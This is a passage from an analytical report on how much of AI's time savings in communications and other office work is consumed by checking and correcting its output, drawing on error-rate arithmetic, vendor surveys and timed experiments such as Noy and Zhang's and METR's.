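The checker next sends each quotation to the person named, who confirms the words and agrees to their use. This takes little work but can involve a long wait, especially if the speaker is a customer whose lawyers want to see the text. The checker should also compare the numbers with each other as well as with their sources. For example, growth of 12% to €340 million implies revenue of about €304 million the year before. If the accounts show €310 million, growth to €340 million would be slightly under 10%, so one of the numbers in the draft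 is wrong even though both looked plausible. The checker should also check units, currencies and periods, and make sure that a rise from 10% to 12% is described as two percentage points, not 2%.

To find omissions, the checker works in the opposite direction, from the evidence to the draft. The checker lists what an investor, employee or reporter would want to know, then looks for it in the text. It helps to write the list before reading the draft, because a fluent draft makes its selection of facts seem natural. For Northfield, the list might include a plant closure in France that accompanied the two openings. This step is slow because no complete list exists of what a draft might omit, and a junior checker may not know about the French plant.

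Lawyers and executives approve the draft last, so that they read a version whose facts have already been checked. Their changes can introduce new claims. If a lawyer replaces "Europe's largest" with "one of Europe's leading", the new wording needs less evidence. But if the chief executive adds that the company is "on track to double in size", somebody has to put that sentence through all the earlier checks, and the lawyer has to read the draft again.

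Approval involves much more waiting than work. A lawyer may spend 15 minutes on a release that has been in a queue for two days. Only the 15 minutes should count against the hours saved, but a communicator with a deadline will notice the two-day wait and may report it when asked in a survey how long checking takes.

Mathematicians can check some of their work much more quickly. Fahn and Li give the example of Lean, a program that can verify every step of a formally written proof. A spreadsheet could check Northfield's growth rate against its revenue in a somewhat similar way. But Fahn and Li argue that most work in organisations depends on judgment and context, and cannot be verified formally. For example, no calculation can settle whether Northfield should mention the French plant.

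### Why better models do not cut checking in proportion

Suppose a release contains 30 claims and the AI gets each one wrong with probability $e$. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance that the release contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - e)^{30}$$

If the error rate is 1% per claim, a draft with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. A better model that cuts the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to 3% and should reduce the time spent on corrections about tenfold. But the checker does not know in advance which claims are wrong, or whether any are, so all 30 still need checking. At a minute and a half each, that takes 45 minutes with either model.

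The work also becomes less rewarding. On average, the checker finds one error per 2.5 hours of checking with the first model and one per 25 hours with the second. A person who checks a release every working day would go more than six weeks between errors, and it is hard to stay attentive for that long when every claim turns out to be correct.

Errors in real drafts are probably not independent. If an AI works from last year's fact sheet, it may get the headcount, the number of offices and the name of the finance director all wrong. If the 30 claims form ten groups of three, and the claims in each group are all wrong together 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error falls from 26% to about 10%, but each bad release has at least three errors. This helps the checker somewhat, because finding one error is a reason to look for others nearby, but the checker still has to find the first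 one without that warning.

There is a good case for checking less as models improve. If a careful person finds 90% of the errors in drafts from the first model, 0.1% of claims are still wrong after checking, and 3% of releases go out with an error. Drafts from the second model have the same error rate without checking. A company that was satisfied with that rate could switch to the second model, stop checking and save 45 minutes on each release.

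To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, a company would need to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors, which means 100 releases and 75 hours of work. The result would apply only to that model and that kind of release. OpenAI brought out GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model guesses more often. A company's measurements of the old model would then have been out of date, and a small communications team may not publish 100 releases in ten weeks.

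Even an error rate reliably held to 0.1% per claim may be too high for some documents. A 30-claim release needs a rate below about one in 3,000 to keep the chance of any error under 1%. At 0.1%, a longer document such as an annual report with 1,000 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

### Polish as a lost signal

Before AI, readers could often judge from a document's appearance how carefully to check it. Fahn and Li argue that length, polish and coherence were imperfect but informative signs of effort, because weak work usually looked weak. A well-organised memo with clean prose had probably taken someone hours, and someone who had spent that long on a subject was more likely to have the facts right. AI produces clean prose quickly whether or not anyone has done the work behind it, so readers can no longer infer effort from appearance.

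As a hypothetical example, suppose a manager receives equal numbers of careful and careless drafts. Without AI, 80% of the careful drafts and 20% of the careless ones are polished. A polished draft then has an 80% chance of being careful, so the manager can reasonably read it faster than a messy one. With AI, 95% of both kinds are polished, and a polished draft has only a 50% chance of being careful, which is what the manager would have assumed before opening it. The drafts may be no worse on average than before, but the manager can no longer use polish to decide which ones to check closely.

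A result from Artificial Analysis fits this argument. The firm tests models on long business assignments that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos, and rates the presentation of the work separately from the quality of the analysis. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the presentation rating rose 293 points and the analysis rating rose 120. On the usual scale for such ratings, Carbon's presentation would win about 84% of comparisons with Argon's, and its analysis about 67%. A reader who judged the new model by how its work looked would overestimate how much its analysis had improved. This comparison covers only two Google models, and AI work does not always look better than it is. For example, the cluttered chart that Fable 5.1 made for Epoch would have put a reader on guard immediately.

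Fahn and Li do not measure how informative polish used to be, and readers may never have learned much from it about press releases. Communicators are professional writers who have always been able to make a thin announcement read well. The loss is probably greater for material that other departments send them. A product manager who writes badly used to send the press office rough notes, and the press officer could see from the gaps which questions to ask. The same manager can now send four fluent pages in which an AI has hidden the gaps.

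A colleague's track record is a better sign of care than a draft's polish, and so is a list of sources, provided that someone opens a few of them. Both require the checker to do more than read the draft. Fahn and Li call the added burden an "evaluation tax", a term close to Ragan and Page's, and argue that the scarce skill in an organisation shifts from writing the first version to judging whether its claims are sound.

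### Accountability to investors and regulators

With the better model, finding one error takes 25 hours of checking, so checking every claim is worthwhile only if an average error would cost the organisation more than those hours do. A wrong profit forecast would cost far more, since investors may trade on it within minutes and a correction the next day does not reverse the trades.

Accountability also changes what a check has to produce. A newsletter editor only needs to be satisfied that a claim is true, but a listed company may later have to show a regulator or a court how it established the claim, so someone must record the source, the date and who confirmed it. Keeping this record takes time even when every claim is correct, and a more accurate model doesn't reduce that time. The record can matter a great deal if the company gets something wrong, because securities fraud claims in the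 US generally require proof that a company misled investors deliberately or recklessly. A company that published an AI's figure without anyone looking at it would find it harder to argue that it had taken care.

One serious error can also outweigh everything else in the document. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, using 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give it no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A results announcement deserves similar treatment, because investors would not forgive an invented figure even if the other 29 claims were right.

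Published errors can also keep circulating after they are corrected. The agenda for Ragan's Austin conference included a workshop on how misinformation, outdated content and poor citations spread through AI search tools, which many people now consult instead of a company's own website. If Northfield publishes the wrong growth rate and corrects it the next day, an AI-generated summary may still repeat the wrong figure to a customer or shareholder weeks later, and Northfield cannot edit the summary.

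## What surveys of workers show

In Ragan's 2026 Communications Benchmark Report, a survey of communicators released in April, about two-thirds of respondents said AI was saving them time and 32% said it was not. None of the public results from surveys of communicators include the hours they spend checking AI-generated work. Surveys of other workers do include those hours, but their results differ widely. In one, rework takes up a little over a third of the time saved, and in another, checking takes slightly more time than AI saves.

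### Communicators

*AI is here to stay*, Ragan's preview of the benchmark report, put the sample at "nearly 900" communicators, while the press release from Ragan (2026) put it at "more than 800". A number like 880 would fit both. Some results also differed slightly, though not enough to change the overall picture. The share of communicators using AI to create more content was 49% in the preview and 50% in the release, and the share putting saved time into strategy was about a third in the preview and 29% in the release.

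In the preview, Ragan called the reasons for the missing savings "unclear", so the survey does not establish that checking is the cause. Some teams may save little time because they use AI too rarely or use it badly. Ragan's State of AI and Communications study, released in March, gives some support to this explanation. It found that 98% of respondents used AI in some way but only about 75% used it regularly (Ragan, 2026). The other 23% or so can't save much time with AI if they seldom use it. However, the respondents were communications executives, and the press release did not include the sample size.

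Some communicators may also have used the time they saved to do more work. Suppose a team writes ten press releases a week at two hours each. If AI cuts the time per release to 80 minutes, including checking and rework, and the team now writes 15, it still works 20 hours. Its members could truthfully say that AI isn't saving them time, although they produce 50% more. Only 5% of respondents in the benchmark survey said AI was reducing headcount, which fits this explanation but would also fit small time savings.

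The survey still puts a rough limit on what Ragan and Page could have found in December. People asked whether AI saves them time will most naturally think of the net time saved, after checking. If the respondents did so, at most about a third of them lost the whole gain to checking. Checking may still have cancelled the gain on many individual tasks, since a writer can lose time on captions and save far more on a white paper.

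The survey that HarrisX ran with Ragan in 2025 looks much more favourable to AI. It found that 95% of organisations used AI in communications, and 96% of those reported a positive impact. But a positive impact doesn't necessarily mean saving time, and 125 of the 400 respondents were chief executives, who rarely check press releases line by line. A smaller share, 70% of the communications leaders, said AI helps them do their jobs more effectively and efficiently, which is closer to the question of speed. That share is close to the two-thirds who save time in Ragan's benchmark survey.

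*AI is here*, by Kim, Kothari and Werner, reports on a survey and focus groups of public relations practitioners, funded by the Page Center at Penn State. It found that 76.9% of practitioners used AI most or all of the time and that practitioners thought it made them more productive. But they lacked confidence that its output was true, and those at small agencies especially said it struggled with local context and specialised knowledge. These doubts help explain why communicators check AI drafts, but the findings don't show how long the checking takes.

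The time spent checking probably depends a great deal on what communicators use AI for. In Ragan's March study, more than 85% used it for brainstorming, about 76% for creating content and 62% for research. A communicator can reject a bad headline idea at a glance, but has to trace a market-size figure to its source. Someone counted as a regular user may therefore do almost no checking if they mainly use AI to brainstorm.

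### Hours saved and hours lost

Calculating an offset share from a survey requires two figures from the same people, the hours AI saves them and the hours they spend checking and fixing its work. Three software companies, Workday, Foxit and Glean, have published both figures or their ratio, but each counted different work as lost time.

Workday's *Beyond Productivity* reports a loss of 37% of the time saved with AI. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people online for Workday in November 2025. All worked full time at organisations with at least 150 employees and $100 million in annual revenue, and all used AI or encountered it in their daily work. Half were directors or above, and 1,601 people answered the employee-only questions.

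Respondents estimated how much time AI saved them each week and how long they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others". The 37% is the ratio of these two totals, so it leaves out the time people spent checking and repairing their own AI drafts. That would be correct if respondents had already subtracted this time from the savings they reported, but the method doesn't show whether they had.

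Workday also counted each answer as the midpoint of the range the respondent chose. If one of the ranges was one to three hours, someone who saved three hours and lost one would count the same as someone who saved one and lost three. Such errors may cancel out across 3,200 people, but they make the 37% less precise than it looks.

Workday reports that only 14% of employees consistently achieve "net-positive outcomes" from AI. This is probably the share who save much time and spend little time fixing AI work, not the share who save any time. Workday sorted people into four groups by whether they were high or low on each of these two measures, and it describes those who saved much and fixed little as the ones who consistently come out ahead. A person who saved seven hours and spent three fixing AI work could fall outside that group despite being four hours better off. It would also be odd for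 the other 86% to gain nothing if people lose only 37% of their savings on average.

The report defines a third figure, 77%, in two ways. One page gives it as the share of the most burdened users who check AI output with more rigour than human work, and another gives it as the share who check with the same or more rigour. Only the first version is evidence of added work, because people who check AI drafts exactly as closely as a colleague's are not necessarily doing any extra checking.

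Foxit, which sells PDF editing software, found much larger losses. Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 office workers and 400 senior executives in the United States and Britain for the company. According to *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026), the executives believed AI saved them 4.6 hours a week, but they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes validating its output. The office workers saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours and 50 minutes reviewing. Checking therefore offset 94% of the executives' savings and 106% of the office workers', a net loss of 14 minutes a week for the office workers.

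The 14-minute loss is too small to support the conclusion that office workers lose time. Workers estimating from memory could easily have underestimated their savings by 10%, and correcting for that would turn the loss into a gain of about eight minutes. Foxit's figures are better evidence that validation takes up most of the reported saving than that it exceeds the saving.

In December 2025 and January 2026, Glean, which sells an AI assistant that searches a company's own documents, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (Glean, 2026) reports that respondents said AI saved them 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 of those hours on what Glean calls "botsitting". This suggests that botsitting offsets 58% of the time saved.

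But botsitting includes more than checking and rework. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* divides most of it into 2.3 hours of giving the AI context, 2.2 hours of supervising its output and 1.7 hours of debugging mistakes. Giving context, such as explaining who a press release is for, is part of prompting. Excluding it leaves 3.9 hours, which offset 35% of the 11 hours that respondents estimated they saved. If respondents didn't subtract the time they spent giving context from that estimate, the gross saving was really 8.7 hours and the share is 45%.

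Glean may have calculated the 11 hours from a percentage instead of asking workers about hours. It also reports that AI automates 27% of workers' output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If Glean did convert the percentage, the 11 hours measure how much work AI does rather than how much time workers have left over.

### Surveys that measure only the loss

Sage, an accounting software company, used the term "verification tax" five months before Ragan and Page did. The market research firm IDC surveyed 2,275 senior finance staff for Sage in February 2026, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sage's *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026) reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week on verification, with 48% spending at least 15 hours and 19% at least 30.

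Sage describes this work as "reconstructing, validating, and defending AI outputs", so the hours are supposed to cover only AI output, not the checking finance departments have always done. But they include more than reading and correcting a draft. In a passage Gaetano quotes, Sage also counts debugging, testing whether the AI gives the same answer twice, and governance review as overhead. A communications department would probably count some of these tasks as IT or legal work.

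Thirteen hours is about a third of a working week, which is surprising given how little these companies had automated. In *Finance leaders say AI ROI is being eroded by trust gaps* (2026), Sage reports that 62% of the organisations surveyed were still manual or rules-based, meaning that people or software with fixed instructions did most of the work. Some respondents may have included checks on ordinary software, or estimated the hours for a whole team. Sage's press releases do not give the wording of the question, and the British release describes IDC's interviews as phone interviews, while the American release describes them as video interviews.

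Answers also vary widely around the average. If the 19% of finance staff who spend at least 30 hours on verification average 32, and the 29% who spend between 15 and 30 average 20, then the remaining 52% must average only about two hours for the overall average to be 13.

Sage did not publish how many hours AI saved, so its 13 hours do not show what share of the savings was offset. Gaetano reports the closest substitute, a question about the time spent working out how an AI reached its conclusions. In response, 26% said this used up more than a quarter of the expected productivity gains, and 22% said more than half. These answers are hard to reconcile with the reported hours. Although 48% spend at least 15 hours a week on verification, only 22% lose more than half of the expected gain, so at least 26% spend that much time without losing more than half. If both questions covered the same work,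 those people expected AI to save them at least 30 hours a week, which is three-quarters of a full-time job. More likely, the questions covered different work or some of the answers were guesses.

Zapier (2026), which sells tools for connecting AI to other software, also measured only the time lost. Its survey of more than 1,100 American AI users at large companies found that they spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. If they meant that AI saved them time, and most of them were right, the average gross saving must have been more than 4.5 hours, but the survey does not show how much more.

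Other surveys covered only whether or how often AI creates extra work. Gaetano reports that in a poll by Insightsoftware, another finance software company, 20% of respondents frequently had extra work from checking AI output and 63% sometimes did, while most saved one to five hours a week. This is one of the few surveys that, like Ragan and Page, used the word "frequently", and only a fifth of respondents chose it. Those respondents did not say that the extra work cancelled the gain.

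Asking whether workers have ever fixed AI-generated work reveals even less about hours, because a manager who repaired one memo in a year counts the same as one who repairs them daily. Founder Reports' *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds* covers an April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers and 38% of staff without management duties said they had fixed or redone work from colleagues who relied too heavily on AI. Part of the gap may arise because managers read work from more people. If one colleague in ten hands in such work, someone who reads the work of four colleagues has a 34% chance of encountering it, and someone who reads the work of eight has a 57% chance.

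*Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort* (Shorb, 2026) reports a later Founder Reports survey, from October, in which most workers who had trained a new employee said that getting good work from AI took just as much effort. This may be true, but training a person largely happens once, while workers have to check every AI draft, so the comparison cannot be converted into weekly hours.

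### Whether "time saved" already allows for checking

Foxit's calculation assumes that people reported their time savings without subtracting the time they spent checking AI's work. But people who are asked "How much time does AI save you?" may well subtract checking time before they answer, in which case Foxit subtracted it twice.

Suppose an office worker says that AI saves 3.6 hours a week and checking takes 3 hours and 50 minutes. If the 3.6 hours are what remains after checking, the gross saving was nearly seven and a half hours, and checking used up 52% of it instead of 106%. In general, if $s$ is the hours lost divided by the hours reportedly saved, and people have already allowed for the loss, the true offset share is

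$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

This can never reach 100%, because a person who still has time left over after checking has, by definition, not lost the whole gain.

| Survey | Reported saving per week | Reported loss per week | Offset share if saving is before the loss | Offset share if saving is after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxit, office workers | 3.6 hours | 3 h 50 min | 106% | 52% |
| Foxit, executives | 4.6 hours | 4 h 20 min | 94% | 49% |
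| Glean, all botsitting | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | 58% | 37% |
| Workday | not published | not published | 37% | 27% |
| Glean, supervising and debugging only | 11 hours | 3.9 hours | 35% | 26% |
| Zapier | not published | 4.5 hours | unknown | unknown |
| Sage | not published | nearly 13 hours | unknown | unknown |

Some respondents probably answered each way, so the true figures may lie between the last two columns. In Foxit's survey, 79% of office workers felt more productive with AI, although Foxit calculated that they lost time. Foxit treats this as a gap between perception and reality. The gap disappears if the workers had already subtracted the time they spent checking, but it could also be real, or they could have been thinking of producing better documents rather than producing them faster.

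The same uncertainty affects surveys that report good news about AI. *AI at Work* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, covers 8,989 regular AI users. Among white-collar staff without management duties, 42% said AI saved them at least a workday a week, compared with 52% of managers and 60% of leaders. These are very large gains if respondents subtracted the time they spent checking, but the gains may be much smaller if they considered only how fast AI produces a draft. BCG's *AI Reshaping Jobs Faster Than Companies Reshaping Work* (2026) adds that 41% reported a higher cognitive load, which the hours saved may not reflect.

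Among BCG's frontline staff, marketing had the highest share saving at least eight hours a week, at 60%. Workday also found that the people who save a lot of time with AI and spend little time correcting its output are concentrated in IT and marketing. Marketing is the closest of these fields to communications, which gives some reason to expect communicators to do better than office workers in general. But marketers also write many advertisements and social media posts, which usually need less checking than an earnings release.

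Most of these surveys also predate the models that communicators now use. Hanover, Glean and IDC had finished theirs by the end of February 2026, and Foxit published its results on 11 March. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, which did far better than GPT-5 on OpenAI's test of professional work. The same people would probably report less rework today, but their checking time may not have fallen as much, since they would still need to read the drafts.

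### Who answered and who paid

The people in these surveys use AI more than most workers do. Gallup found that in August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Among employees in Workday's sample nine months earlier, the shares were 46% and 87%. The hours in Workday's survey are therefore a poor guide to the average employee's experience, but they may reflect communicators' experience better than a national sample would, because most communicators also use AI regularly.

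The executives in Foxit's survey are less typical. All 400 were responsible for introducing AI at their organisations, and they spent over four hours a week checking its output. Tom's Hardware's *Over 80% of companies report no productivity gains from AI so far* describes a survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics institute, in which executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so most of them could not have spent four hours checking its output.

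In Workday's *The Productivity Paradox*, the Workday executive Kazmaier says that the most frequent AI users also spend the most time verifying its output. Heavy users naturally spend more hours checking, so this does not show that they benefit less. Suppose a light user saves one hour a week and spends 45 minutes checking, while a heavy user saves ten hours and spends four checking. The heavy user checks for more than five times as long but loses only 40% of the gain, compared with 75% for the light user. To show that heavy users benefit less, Workday would need to publish the ratio of checking time to time saved for each group.

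Most of the companies that paid for these surveys sell a remedy for the problem they found. Glean blames a lack of context and sells software that gives AI context. Sage found that finance staff need explainable AI, and promotes its own products as explainable. Foxit calls for better integration and less validation, and sells AI document tools. Workday (2026) concludes that reinvesting in people is the fastest way to reduce rework, and sells software for managing staff. BCG, which sells strategy advice, found that a clear strategy increased AI's impact five times as much as better tools did.

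The companies' interests do not show that any of the figures are wrong, and not all of those interests favour a high offset share. A company that sells AI also wants customers to believe in large savings. The most useful result for it is a large gain together with a large loss, because that makes AI worth buying and the company's product worth adding. The choice of what to count deserves more suspicion than the answers. Using the same responses, Glean included prompting in botsitting and so raised the apparent loss from 35% to 58%.

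### Why surveys are still needed

These surveys rely on workers' estimates of how long they spend checking and how much time AI saves them, and people are poor at estimating time. Checking time is hard to estimate because checking has no clear end, as Feigh observed, and because it blends into reading and editing. Time saved is even harder to estimate because respondents have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. In the timed trial of experienced programmers, participants misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower.

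If a worker overstates both the time saved and the time spent checking by half, the offset share stays the same. But there is little reason to expect equal errors, since the worker did the checking and can only imagine the longer job that AI replaced. People may also remember a frustrating hour spent on an invented statistic better than ten routine drafts that needed no changes.

Some workers may also distort their answers. In Glean's survey, 33% said they play down how much AI helps them, 32% hide that they use it, and 33% exaggerate their AI skills. Workers who fear replacement have a reason to report a lot of checking, and those who want to look skilled have a reason to report large time savings. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem but probably do not remove it.

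Asking workers is often the only way to learn how they check AI output. Suppose a communicator asks an AI for a press release, opens the company's accounts to confirm the revenue, phones the finance director about a forecast and rewrites two paragraphs in Word. The AI company's log shows one prompt and then no activity for 45 minutes. Word may have a record of the edits, and the phone system may have a record of the call, but no system connects them to the AI draft. Glean similarly notes that organisations can count licences, prompts and AI agents but have little view of the time employees spend correcting output. Software can sometimes detect that a worker reran a prompt, but not how long the worker spent deciding whether to trust the result.

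If researchers ignored self-reports, they would in effect count this time as zero, which is certainly wrong. It would make more sense to ask people, preferably the same day, about the last AI draft they worked on rather than a typical week. Researchers could ask how long the prompting, checking and rework each took, and how long the last similar piece took to write by hand. Ragan reached more than 800 communicators for its benchmark report, and with these four questions it could have calculated an offset share for the profession.

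## What timed experiments and field studies show

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of surveys, which is that people have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and then time everyone. In two of the best-known trials, professionals finished writing tasks in 40% less time with AI, while experienced programmers took 19% longer. The writers checked almost nothing, whereas the programmers' work had to pass review, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

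### Press releases and other writing

The trial closest to a communicator's work took place in January and February 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave two writing tasks each to 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes and included press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Everyone did the first task without AI. Half then got access to ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time, for the second. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used it.

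On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group offered ChatGPT took 11 minutes less, and their grades were 18% higher. Only 80% of that group used it, so the effect on actual users was probably larger.

The ChatGPT group spent very little of the remaining 16 minutes checking the output. A third said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who said they edited were active for 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and most of their changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. Those who spent longer editing did not get better grades.

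Participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment had little reason to check the AI's output, because the tasks did not require precise factual accuracy. Noy and Zhang considered adding such a requirement, but thought that exhaustively fact-checking open-ended answers would exceed their budget for graders.

The 11 minutes are therefore close to a gross saving, and checking would cancel them if it took 11 minutes longer than for a release written without AI. At a minute and a half per claim, that is enough time to check about seven claims, which is how many the single sentence about Northfield's pumps contains. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the saving in real jobs, but suspected that ChatGPT would still often be useful.

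In a larger and more recent trial, reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, revised October 2026), Ju and Aral paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write copy and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. People working with AI made 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs. Since a human pair has two workers, this implies that one person with AI made about three-quarters as many ads as two people together.

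Raters preferred the text of the AI-assisted ads but the images from the human pairs. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on X, where they appeared about five million times, the two kinds performed similarly overall. People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the copy. These results are encouraging for teams that write many short promotional texts, but they are weak evidence about fact-heavy work, because an ad for a report makes few claims that anyone needs to trace.

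Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on longer professional tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average. Each participant worked without AI or with one of 13 models. Base pay per task was fixed, so base pay per minute measures speed. It was 81% higher with AI, and grades rose from 3.32 to 3.91 out of seven.

The gain depended heavily on the kind of task. For analysis and writing, AI added $0.83 of base pay per minute. For tasks that involved several steps in other software, or finding information in PDFs of more than 100 pages, it added $0.18, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A communicator's work pulling figures from an annual report may be closer to the second kind of task. However, Merali's participants used plain chatbots with few tools, and today's AI agents can open the files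 themselves.

In a trial with consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4 for a task chosen because it looked routine but the model was bad at it. As Lijo recounts, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 saves time overall only if someone can correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which is unlikely once a client has acted on the advice.

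On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants were 25% faster and the quality of their work rose. Measuring only time would have shown a gain both on these tasks and on those that did not suit it.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) provides a rare record of hours spent on a long document where facts mattered. Thirteen authors used an AI assistant to write a report on climate change, logging about 46.5 hours over 104 versions. They spent 73% of that time on the second phase, in which they expanded the AI's draft. The number of references grew from 26 in the draft to 67 in the final report. Without a comparison group, the log cannot show whether AI saved time, but it does show how much work can remain after the first draft. Some of that work was writing and adding material, not checking.

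### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial in which AI slowed people down, run by researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

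Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers' time included any changes a reviewer asked for, so this trial comes much closer than Noy and Zhang's to measuring finished work.

Checking explains only part of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and found that programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, and about 11 of those minutes (9%) go to reviewing and cleaning up. Without that work the task would still take 108 minutes, so by this count AI saved no time that checking could offset.

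The 9% probably understates the time spent checking, because testing and debugging were labeled separately, and some of that work must have been on code the AI wrote. The recordings also cover only some of the tasks. But the trial supports a "verification tax" less strongly than Frey suggests in the Social Europe commentary, where it is the main example of checking outweighing the benefit of AI, though Frey also lists prompting and waiting among the causes.

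The programmers also spent time reworking and discarding the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code it wrote. Three-quarters said they read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and writing the code by hand.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that the programmers already knew well. They could do these quickly by hand, and they knew things about the project that the AI could not use because no document recorded them. A press officer who has written a company's results announcements for ten years may have more in common with METR's programmers than with the professionals who wrote press releases for imaginary situations in 2023.

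The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found a slowdown of 19% for the typical task but 24% for total hours. With a method better suited to so few programmers, the margin of error around the 19% just includes zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. Ragan and Page's word "frequently" refers to this kind of share, which even a carefully timed trial could hardly narrow down.

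METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, with the returning group's running from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others.

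*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the speed-up across the whole sample at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using an AI model to estimate how long tasks would have taken by hand. It applied this to 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes code. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with the agent, but METR treats this as a loose upper limit on the real gain.

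METR no longer expects its 19% slowdown result to hold, so the result can't be treated as a fact about AI in general. It is still good evidence that skilled people can lose time with a tool they like.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The programmers in the first METR trial did not notice that they were slower with AI. Beforehand they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken them 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 80.

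The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with or without AI, but they were wrong about the difference AI made. The outside experts METR asked were also wrong about this. Economists predicted a 39% time saving, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people also underestimate how long AI takes on everyday tasks such as arithmetic, editing a sentence or answering a simple question. In three studies with 2,691 people, every task took less than five minutes by hand. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them with or without a chatbot. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They predicted the time without AI almost exactly, but they expected the tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, when they actually took 86.

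Yu and colleagues also timed prompting and reading separately, so the offset share can be estimated from timings instead of memory. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds, and reading and processing the answer took 37.6. People without AI took 93.7 seconds, so AI saved 45 seconds before counting the time spent on the answer, which used up 84% of that saving. Not all of that reading was checking, since people also have to read an answer to use it. On the easiest tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower.

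One possible reason for the illusion is that people judge time partly by effort. In the same study, AI reduced the effort people reported from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale but barely changed the time they took. Some of METR's programmers likewise said that working with AI took less effort. A communicator who finds correcting a draft easier than writing one from scratch may sincerely report saving an hour that they did not save. Less effort is still a benefit, and some people would gladly spend a few extra minutes to get it.

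Practice did not correct the mistake, at least within a single session. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The people who had used AI were also less likely to recognise that they would be faster without it.

If workers generally overestimate how much AI saves them, checking offsets a larger share of the saving than the surveys suggest. For example, if AI saved Glean's respondents only half as much before checking as they reported, supervising and debugging would use up 71% of the saving instead of 35%. However, neither experiment involved a full working week, and people may judge better after using the same tool for months.

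### Customer support, law and medicine

In customer support, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents at a software company as it gradually gave them an AI tool that suggested replies during live chats. Frey puts the average gain in problems resolved per hour at about 14%, which means each problem took about 12% less time. Less skilled agents resolved 30% more problems per hour, according to Lijo's summary of the published results, while the most skilled gained little or nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly.

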